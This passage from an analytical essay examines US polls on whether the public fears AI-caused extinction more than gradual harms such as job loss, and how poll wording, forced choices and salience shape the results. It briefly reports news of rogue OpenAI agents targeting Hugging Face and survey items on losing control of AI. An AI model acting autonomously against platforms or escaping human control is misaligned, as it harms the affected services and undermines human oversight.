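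Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2023 slightly more Republicans (6 percent) than Democrats (3 percent) saw AI as the most likely cause of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports more concern among Democrats. In its poll from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. The question covered every kind of AI risk, so the divide is not only about extinction.

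### Two polls from September 2026

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the poll asked about the risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity". Seventeen percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Press reports rounded the 63 percent total up to "about two-thirds". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

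It is hard to know whether the 17 percent were almost certain that AI will destroy humanity or only that it could. Someone who holds the second, much weaker belief may still think the disaster will probably never happen. Reporters also make the answers sound more alarming when they combine them, because "at least a moderate risk" includes people who chose the middle of the scale.

One idea behind the distraction hypothesis is that AI companies use talk of doom to promote their products. In the same poll, 26% of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed them.

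Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest figure of any recent poll on the subject. It reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent were not concerned at all. More people feared humans using AI to do harm than feared autonomous AI agents, so the danger they had in mind may not have been an AI acting alone.

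Neither result by itself shows that concern rose. In a 2023 poll, 76 percent of American voters believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans. The polls differ in wording and population, so they don't establish that opinion stayed the same over the three years. But 73 percent on a question like Quinnipiac's would not have been surprising in 2023.

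### Why "could" draws more agreement than "likely"

The table lists the main results by wording.

| What people were asked about | Pollster | Fieldwork | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | Apr 2023 | 9 |
| The same within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | Apr 2023 | 22 |
| Extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, no deadline | YouGov | Spring 2023 | 44 |
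| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | Spring 2023 | 46 |
| The same | YouGov | Nov–Dec 2024 | 36 |
| The same | YouGov | Mar–Apr 2026 | 45 |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Public First | Sept 2026 | 63 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | 73 |

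Quinnipiac's wording makes it easy to agree. "Could potentially" covers anything possible, however improbable, and "threaten" includes dangers that people survive. "Future AI systems" sets no deadline, so a respondent may be thinking of the next century. Someone who is only a little uneasy can choose "somewhat concerned".

People who think extinction is unlikely still have good reason to be concerned about it. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million. Someone who believed the chance was 1 percent could tell one pollster that they were very concerned and another that extinction was not at all likely, without contradicting themselves.

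Many Americans may hold roughly this view. When Rethink Priorities earlier asked people how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent and the median was about 15 percent. Most of these people would presumably not call extinction "likely", but nearly all gave it some chance. Estimates like these are rough because people who have no idea often choose a round number such as 50 percent, which raises the median.

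Whether a poll asks if people are concerned about extinction or if they think it likely may matter less than it seems to. In YouGov's polling from spring 2023, 46 percent were concerned about extinction and 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely. The time period seems to matter much more. When Rethink Priorities asked the same respondents about two periods, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely was more than twice as high for 50 years as for 10. YouGov set no deadline, and its figure was double the 50-year one, though "somewhat likely" is probably also easier to choose than "moderately likely". Results for "likely" questions still vary between recent polls, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters call extinction likely.

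The way a pollster handles uncertainty also changes the total. YouGov offers "not sure" as an answer, and 18 percent chose it for the extinction question in spring 2026. Only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its figure from 45 percent to 54 percent, which closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac's. The rest could come from the wording, a real change in opinion between April and September, or both.

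### Whether the summer's events changed opinion

The September polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI, including an incident in which rogue OpenAI agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Just before the Politico poll, as Landymore describes, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay. Quinnipiac's announcement refers to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

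These events may well have frightened people, but their timing alone doesn't prove it. Before the summer, the last national figure from YouGov's repeated question was from early April, so anything that happened in the following five months could explain a change. Concern had also been rising since late 2024. The political divide had begun to appear before the summer too, when a YouGov question about technology in general ending the human race found Democrats 9 points more concerned than Republicans.

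The Politico poll also cannot separate the effects of several possible causes. The Hugging Face incident, the resignation, Amodei's essay and months of election campaigning in which AI data centres were a prominent issue all came before it.

Conservatives were about as concerned in September as in 2023, which is hard to explain if news of rogue AI agents alarmed people directly. People may have interpreted the news according to their politics. The Express Tribune notes that President Donald Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk, and his supporters may have followed his lead. Liberals may have become more concerned because they distrust a president who promotes AI, regardless of what happened at Hugging Face. But the divide depends partly on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least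 a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain".

Broader opinions of AI hardly changed. In September, 53 percent of people polled by Quinnipiac said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. General alarm therefore showed no sign of growing by mid-July. This does not rule out an effect on extinction concern later in the summer, because people can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without expecting AI to make daily life worse.

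Researchers would get better evidence by asking the same people about extinction before and after an event, and comparing those who had heard about it with those who had not. This comparison would still be imperfect, because people who follow AI news may differ from others to begin with. In late 2024, long before the incident, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were already more concerned than others. Focus groups can explore how people reasoned about the incident, but they can't measure how many people changed their minds.

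### Whether the gap with job loss has narrowed

Quinnipiac's similar figures for extinction and job loss are weak evidence that concern about extinction has caught up, because one poll measured concern about a possibility and the other asked for a prediction. In September, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and in March, 70 percent expected it to reduce job opportunities. A question on whether AI "could potentially threaten" jobs might have produced a figure well above 73 percent.

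In spring 2026, YouGov made a fairer comparison possible by asking the same people about both harms on the same scale of concern. Seventy-six percent were concerned about the replacement of human jobs and 45 percent about the end of the human race, a gap of 31 points. More people were unsure about extinction than about jobs, but excluding unsure respondents only narrows the gap to about 29 points.

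Pollsters would have to ask both questions again to measure a change in this gap, but the September figures for liberals and conservatives cover only extinction. The closest available comparison is between concern about extinction and YouGov's question to workers about losing their own job or hours. Workers' concern barely changed between 2023 and spring 2026, and concern about extinction was back near its 2023 level, so the gap was almost the same. On this measure, concern about extinction was about 10 points higher, because far fewer people fear for their own job than for jobs in general.

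Each question can also be compared with its own earlier results. Concern about extinction rose by 9 points in YouGov's polls between late 2024 and spring 2026. Expectations of job losses rose too, by 14 points in about a year in Quinnipiac's polls and by 7 points in just under two years in Pew's. According to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, the share of workers in Quinnipiac's polls who feared that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent over the same year, although YouGov's similar question showed no such rise. The periods and questions differ too much to show which concern grew faster, but there is no sign that concern about extinction was catching up with concern about job losses before the summer.

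The gap has probably narrowed since then among liberals. Their concern about extinction rose by 19 points after 2023, and if their concern about jobs was already high, it had little room to rise as much. The national effect is smaller. If about a quarter of adults are liberals and a third are moderates, and moderates' concern did not change, national concern about extinction would have risen from 46 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent. If moderates' concern rose as much as liberals' did, the national figure would be about 57 percent, still 19 points below the 76 percent who were concerned about job replacement in spring 2026. By this rough arithmetic, the gap would have closed only if concern about extinction had risen far more among moderates than among liberals, or if concern about jobs had fallen sharply.

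Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. However, people who want AI under human control do not necessarily fear extinction. They may be thinking of a machine that refuses a loan or chooses a military target. YouGov's spring survey had already found a similar result, with slightly more people concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making than about job replacement.

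Democrats are more concerned than Republicans about extinction, and they are also more pessimistic about the gradual harms of job loss and misinformation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm employment, and 57 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans expected it to make online news and information less accurate. If concern about extinction pushed out concern about other harms, Democrats might be expected to worry less about jobs and misinformation. The results are therefore evidence against a simple trade-off, though they cannot rule out some distraction.

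## Questions that make people compare kinds of harm

Making people choose between harms can reveal a ranking that doesn't appear when they rate each harm separately, but their answers depend on which options the pollster offers.

Poll results can change a great deal when people are asked to compare AI with other risks. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls updated until early 2024, includes a 2017 poll in which 50 percent of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In a 2018 survey, Americans ranked AI around last among 15 global risks. The samples differed, but opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a year. It seems more likely that many people will agree with an alarming statement about AI when they are not asked to compare AI with other risks.

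### Human misuse or autonomous AI

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

One answer's lead over another has its own margin of error. If shares p₁ and p₂ of n respondents choose the two answers, the margin is 1.96 × √([p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²]/n). In a poll of 1,000 people with shares of 52 and 33 percent, the margin would be about 5.6 points, so the 19-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

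This forced choice between people misusing AI and AI acting on its own does not compare gradual harm with extinction, because each answer covers both extinction and lesser harms. People can use AI for fraud, but they could also use it to design a plague that kills everyone. An autonomous agent could steal from a few bank accounts or end humanity. Job loss fits neither answer well, because an employer who replaces staff with software is not usually trying to harm humanity.

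The 33 percent figure for autonomous agents also does not measure how many people fear extinction. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 40 percent of all respondents had this concern but did not choose autonomous agents.

CBS News polled Americans about the same two dangers that month. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to do harm. Since both groups were majorities, respondents must have been able to express both worries. Misuse therefore ranks first whether or not people have to choose, which makes that ranking more credible. But someone who saw only the forced-choice result might conclude that only a minority fear autonomous AI, when a majority did in the CBS poll.

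### The poll that put catastrophe first

The main result that conflicts with the usual ranking comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank. It reported in 2023 that Americans' top priority for AI was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, and that relatively few prioritised harms such as job loss and bias.

The result depends heavily on how the question described the options. "Dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" is a very broad category that could include engineered diseases, cyberattacks, weapons that fail and AI that escapes human control, while job loss and bias are single harms. When people can choose only one option, a broad one attracts everyone whose particular fear it covers. The word "dangerous" also makes the option hard to turn down. So the result is decent evidence that people wanted protection from some kind of disaster, but much weaker evidence that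 they put extinction ahead of job loss.

Two other questions from the institute that year had similar problems. AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* describes a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September 2023. Forty-six percent preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats" and 22 percent on "weaker known near term threats", so about a third chose neither. If the question used the same words as this summary, respondents read that the near-term threats were weaker before they chose between the two. Someone who thinks job loss is the more powerful threat would have had no suitable answer.

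In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,132 registered voters that autumn about President Biden's executive order on AI, 71 percent thought it most important to restrict potentially dangerous capabilities, while 15 percent preferred to expand consumers' access to AI and lower prices. The question compared a harm with a benefit, and people who care most about jobs could easily have chosen the restrictions too.

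The AI Policy Institute was open about its aims in its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It noted that much public discussion was about jobs, and said that it would concentrate on policies to prevent catastrophe and reduce the risk of extinction. It also wanted to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. In *New Polling* (2026), it described its work as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. Its home page now emphasises "independent research and polling".

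These aims do not make the figures false. YouGov carried out the institute's first surveys, and the institute publishes its questions and full results, so others can check its summaries. But an organisation that wants to direct attention to catastrophe has a reason to ask questions that draw out concern about it, and to put the most striking answers in its headlines. For example, the institute's headline figure in 2023 was that 76 percent of voters saw AI as an eventual threat to human existence. The AI Impacts catalogue shows that this figure combined 24 percent who were extremely concerned, 19 percent who were very concerned and 33 percent who were somewhat concerned.

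In the institute's July 2023 survey, voters considered seven possible risks from AI, and the most common concern was its use to hack their personal data (81 percent). In a Public First survey that March, people chose rising unemployment as the most important of seven risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts reviewed the polls available that year and concluded that misinformation, automation and surveillance were the most salient risks to the public, ahead of losing control of AI.

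In the Public First survey, 55 percent said governments should try to prevent AI and robots from taking human jobs, and 29 percent said they should not. The conflict therefore does not seem to arise because people worried about job losses but thought the government should not deal with them.

### Why worry and priority can differ

A better explanation may be that the harm that worries someone most isn't always the one they most want to prevent. In an example with invented numbers, Maria thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI will cause mass unemployment within 20 years and a 1 percent chance that it will kill everyone. She rates the harm of mass unemployment at 1 and the harm of extinction at 1,000.

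| | Mass unemployment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 70% | 1% |
| Severity | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm (likelihood × severity) | 0.7 | 10 |
| Share of that harm the government could prevent | 50% | 2% |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.35 | 0.2 |

If a pollster asks Maria which harm worries her more, she says unemployment, because she thinks it will probably happen and news of layoffs often reminds her of it. If the pollster asks which harm the government should prevent first, she may say extinction, because its expected harm is about 14 times that of unemployment. It would remain the larger expected harm unless she thought the probability of extinction was below 0.07 percent. Both answers are reasonable and reflect the same beliefs.

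Maria could also answer that the government should start with jobs. Suppose she believes that retraining and unemployment benefits could prevent half the harm from job losses, but that regulation could remove only a fiftieth of the extinction risk. Starting with jobs would then do more good, as the last row of the table shows. A pollster who hears "jobs" cannot tell whether Maria thinks extinction is unlikely, not much worse than unemployment, or impossible for the government to prevent.

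It is unclear how many people reason like Maria. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equally serious. Someone who sees two harms as equally serious would usually put the likelier one first under both questions, so Maria's example would not apply to them. Rating scales might hide some of the difference in seriousness, though, because someone who has already rated mass unemployment near the top of a short scale has little room to rate extinction as far worse.

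### When people can give priority to both

More recent evidence suggests that many Americans want the government to deal with both kinds of harm. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, about eight in ten adults gave high priority to protecting workers, and about as many did so for keeping AI under human control. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

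If exactly 80 percent of people rated each goal highly, at least 60 percent must have rated both highly, because at most 40 percent could have rated one or both lower. The true overlap is probably larger, since people who want one kind of protection tend to want others.

Respondents gave protecting workers and controlling AI similarly high ratings, but they did not rate every goal that highly. Only about half gave promoting technological innovation such a high rating, and slightly fewer gave one to competing with China, Ortutay and Sanders report. Labow also found that similar proportions of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to protecting workers and controlling AI, while the parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

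These answers count against the idea that most people treat the two goals as rivals, but they do not show which goal people would give up if the government could pursue only one. To find that out, a question would have to state what would be lost by choosing each goal. Quinnipiac stated a trade-off when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Eighty-six percent were in favour and 9 percent against. However, many respondents would not have minded slower development. When the same poll offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

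### How the alternatives change the answer

In a forced choice, support for an option depends heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives examples from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, whom the institute recruited through opt-in panels. The survey compared three approaches to advanced AI in pairs: no regulation, mandatory safety standards, and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's.

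| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19–20% |

A headline could truthfully say that 63 percent of voters chose a ban or that 21 percent did, depending on the alternatives offered. Neither figure measures support for a ban regardless of the alternatives. The three results are consistent because voters preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The institute interprets the 63 percent as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition.

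Support for banning local data centres changed in a similar way. The ban was worded identically both times, but 57 percent chose it over a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and only 38 percent chose it over one with safeguards. The safeguards included protections against extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. Someone who accepted the data centre with safeguards may have cared about human extinction, local jobs or both, so we can't tell from the answer which harm mattered more.

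The same problem affects a question about goals in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of the June survey. Seventy-one percent prioritized keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent prioritized developers' freedom to innovate and bring the benefits of AI to the public. In the AP-NORC survey that September, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important. The two samples differ, but the wording probably matters more. The institute's question combined security with competition, mentioned enemies, and did not offer protecting jobs or preventing catastrophe as a goal.

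Statements that people can only accept or reject may exaggerate agreement further. In the survey, 84% of voters agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. This statement combines a claim about the risk with a proposal for Congress, so someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to look into it has no obvious answer. Voters also didn't have to compare losing control of AI with other harms, so their agreement does not show that they would rank it above unemployment.

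A fairer forced choice between the two kinds of harm would describe each in similar detail, leave out words like "weaker" and "dangerous", and make clear whether the question is about worry or government action. It would also let people answer "both equally", since otherwise some will pick almost at random. MaxDiff solves part of the problem by comparing each item with many others, so no single alternative determines its score.

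### How experts compared 24 risks

Experts also find it difficult to single out one harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from several countries in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers (the Delphi method). When each expert had to pick three of 24 risks, the choices were spread widely.

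The experts also estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers or states had the highest average severity, both 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The other three risks in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Misinformation, which the public worries about more than extinction, was therefore in the same top five as the capabilities described in many warnings of catastrophe.

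The inequality and unemployment category was not in the top five. But when the experts imagined that organisations and governments had taken practical steps to reduce the risks, it was one of only five categories that they still gave more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe by late 2030. AI systems pursuing unintended goals, which is closer to the popular idea of a rogue AI, were in neither group of five. The experts may still have taken rogue AI seriously, because "dangerous capabilities" also covered mass harm from AI whose goals conflict with people's, and the five-year limit leaves out any catastrophe that they expected later.

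The categories make it hard to compare these results with Quinnipiac's choice between humans and autonomous agents. Saeri and colleagues' weapons and cyberattacks category covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while their dangerous capabilities category covers capabilities that could cause harm through misuse, conflicting goals or accident. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap, and that an AI helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

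"Catastrophic" also had a much broader meaning in the study than human extinction. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues caution that these thresholds may not be equivalent. Treating the first two as equal would value each death at $100,000. By this definition, AI could cause a catastrophe through unemployment alone. If respondents to the AI Policy Institute's 2023 question understood "catastrophic" this broadly, some of those who put catastrophe first may have been thinking about jobs.

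## Where AI stands among the public's other worries

Ranking AI harms against one another does not show how much people worry about AI compared with prices, war or illness. A person may put job loss at the top of a list of AI harms and go for months without thinking about AI. Such rankings alone therefore can't refute the claim that gradual harms don't stand out in people's minds. Testing that claim requires surveys that measure concern about AI against people's other worries.

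### Why people can be concerned but rarely think about AI

People can tell a pollster that they are very concerned about ten things in a row without having to choose between them. But when the pollster asks for the one or two most important issues, they can name AI only by leaving out something else, often a problem they are already dealing with, such as the rent or a medical bill.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that elites and institutions influence policy more than the public does when an issue has low salience. Even if most people want AI regulated, legislators risk little by ignoring them when few base their votes on the issue.

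A poll by the magazine *The Argument* shows how large the gap between belief and salience can be. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 percent said that human extinction from AI was likely. Only 6 percent listed AI as one of their two top issues, and Jain reports that 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not list AI. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

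| Percent of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Did not say it was likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7 percent of people who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction listed it as a leading issue, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the true share in the first group could be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent, but even at the high end, about nine in ten of them did not list AI.

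Jain's headline goes too far in describing these voters as people who "don't care". They had only two choices. Someone who expects extinction in the distant future, or doubts that any politician can prevent it, may reasonably choose the cost of living and health care.

The table is also relevant to the distraction hypothesis, because about two-thirds of the people who listed AI did not call extinction likely. Most of them probably had some other harm in mind, although a few may have feared extinction while thinking it unlikely. Three years after the best-known warnings, extinction had evidently not taken over the public's list of political priorities, so gradual harms are not the only ones with low salience.

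Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly, though Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis. As evidence, the two point out that in most industries voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is already greatest. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022.

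The comparison works better for sudden harms than for gradual ones. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* on a single day, but automation could eliminate jobs gradually over twenty years, and people may get used to it, as Gilbert thought Los Angeles drivers had got used to traffic. The explanation fits extinction even less well because nobody could learn from experiencing it, though a smaller AI disaster might make extinction seem less theoretical.

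### A similar pattern in five countries

A year earlier, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to campaign for responsible AI, had found that people gave AI little priority in Europe as well as the United States. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that war, unemployment, climate change and mental health ranked above AI when people judged which problems were important.

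Few of these people were relaxed about AI when asked about it directly, and only 31 percent were confident that it would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, were concerned about losing control of AI. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) adds that people expected AI to make their lives worse in personal ways, for example by eroding relationships. The foundation announced these results under a headline about a public "ready to mobilize", which is hard to reconcile with AI's low place on the list of problems. Its explanation is that people can be mobilised through things they already care about. In its later message test, warnings about jobs and children did best.

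Internet searches are a rough measure of what people think about unprompted. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine.

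This fits the idea that public attention follows events. A user may come to rely on a chatbot over months of conversation, but the wider public hears about it only after a death. However, search data cannot show how people felt. Someone afraid of losing their job to AI would be more likely to search for vacancies than for "AI regulation".

### Signs of greater salience in 2026

The share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 47 percent in June 2025, but only to 48 percent by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If AI became more salient in 2026, it was therefore not because many more people had heard a lot about it. Pew dropped a one-sentence definition of AI from the question in 2026, which could hide a small change.

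AI's highest ranking comes from a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. People's fears covered both gradual harm and existential risk. Job displacement, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common, and many people described AI "taking control".

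A third of the public is far more than *The Argument*'s 6 percent, but the questions differ. Asking about the next five years makes people more likely to choose a fast-changing technology over problems they have today, while a voter choosing political issues may leave out something they expect to matter later. The five-year survey also included countries such as Nigeria, India and Brazil, but this probably did not raise the figure much, because people there were more hopeful about AI than Americans and Canadians were. Neither survey repeated an earlier question, so these results alone cannot show that AI became a more prominent concern.

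Chapman University's annual survey of American fears may show a rise in concern about AI relative to other worries. It questioned 1,221 adults online in April 2026, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese article on the results. Two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time: that it would harm the political process, in third place, and that it would hurt the economy, in seventh.

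Neither could have entered the list before. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) contains the previous year's complete list, and its only item on AI is the replacement of people in the workforce. Ayhan's *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of an English report, explains that the researchers added separate questions about fears of AI in 2026. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were afraid or very afraid.

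| Fear | 2025 | Rank in 2025 | 2026 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1 | 1 | 61.1 | 1 |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3 | 6 | 58.0 | 2 |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | – | 51.9 | 3 |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9 | 2 | 51.8 | 4 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2 | 3 | 50.6 | 5 (tied) |
| AI hurting the economy | not asked | – | 49.7 | 7 |
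| Biological warfare | 52.3 | 12 | 48.2 | 9 |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9 | 15 | 47.3 | 10 |
| AI replacing people at work | 49.2 | 17 | 47.3 or less | 11 to 25 |

Most of the other fears became less common between the two surveys, so a fear could reach the top ten with a smaller share of respondents. Fear of a terrorist attack rose five places even though fewer people reported it. At 51.9 percent, fear of AI's harm to politics would have ranked 13th in 2025, and fear of its harm to the economy would have ranked 17th.

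Fear of AI replacing workers is the only AI item in both years' surveys, and it did not rise. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) lists it in the top 25 but outside the top ten, so its share was at most 47.3 percent. That is a drop of at least about 2 points, which could be due to chance because the 2026 survey alone has a margin of error of about 2.8 points.

The same margin undermines the headline of Tangermann (2026), *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*. The gap between 51.9 and 51.8 percent amounts to about one respondent, and fear of AI hurting the economy was slightly less common than fear of a loved one dying. Tangermann also quotes Chapman sociologist Ashley Wendell Kranjac, who warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

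When surveyed, about half of Americans say they fear what AI will do to politics and the economy, roughly as many as fear serious illness in the family. But respondents were rating fears from a list, which doesn't measure how often they think about each one. Someone who fears both AI and a parent's death may think about the parent every day and about AI only when asked.

Using AI does not seem to increase this fear. カラパイア reports that 46 percent of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. This is consistent with Jain's explanation, which is about experiencing harm, because many weekly users have presumably found AI useful.

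### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether people would act on their concern. The main targets were data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Opponents of their development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and all three winners had campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

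Polls of what decided people's votes seem to conflict. In a post-election poll by the Republican research firm Cygnal, AI came last, at 1 percent. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent called AI data centres the country's most important issue. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the exit polls. In a Quinnipiac University poll weeks before the election, 73 percent said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

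These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. A voter could call data centres, prices, abortion and the president all major factors in the exit polls, but could name only one most important issue in the NBC poll. Data centres mattered to many people, but few put them first. The 3 percent who did would be about 30 people in a poll of 1,000. Reason argues that this is still a big change from 2024, when nobody would have named data centres. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a 2024 poll that offered the same answer.

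Polls that ask what drove people's votes can also miss an issue on which the candidates agree. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing them no longer set anyone apart. The exit polls fit this explanation. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates. In the Cygnal poll, voters who were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

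Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. How much this anger helped is uncertain, because Republicans were unpopular for many other reasons.

People can also oppose data centres for reasons other than worry about AI. According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centres was higher electricity prices, while others mentioned water, the environment or surveillance. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing.

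The backlash against data centres is good evidence that people will act against a gradual harm when it has a visible target. Electricity bills rise slowly and for many reasons, but residents can try to block a proposed data centre at the planning stage. Growing dependence on chatbots worried more than half of Anthropic's respondents, but there is no comparable local project for them to oppose.

### Whether people count job loss as an AI issue

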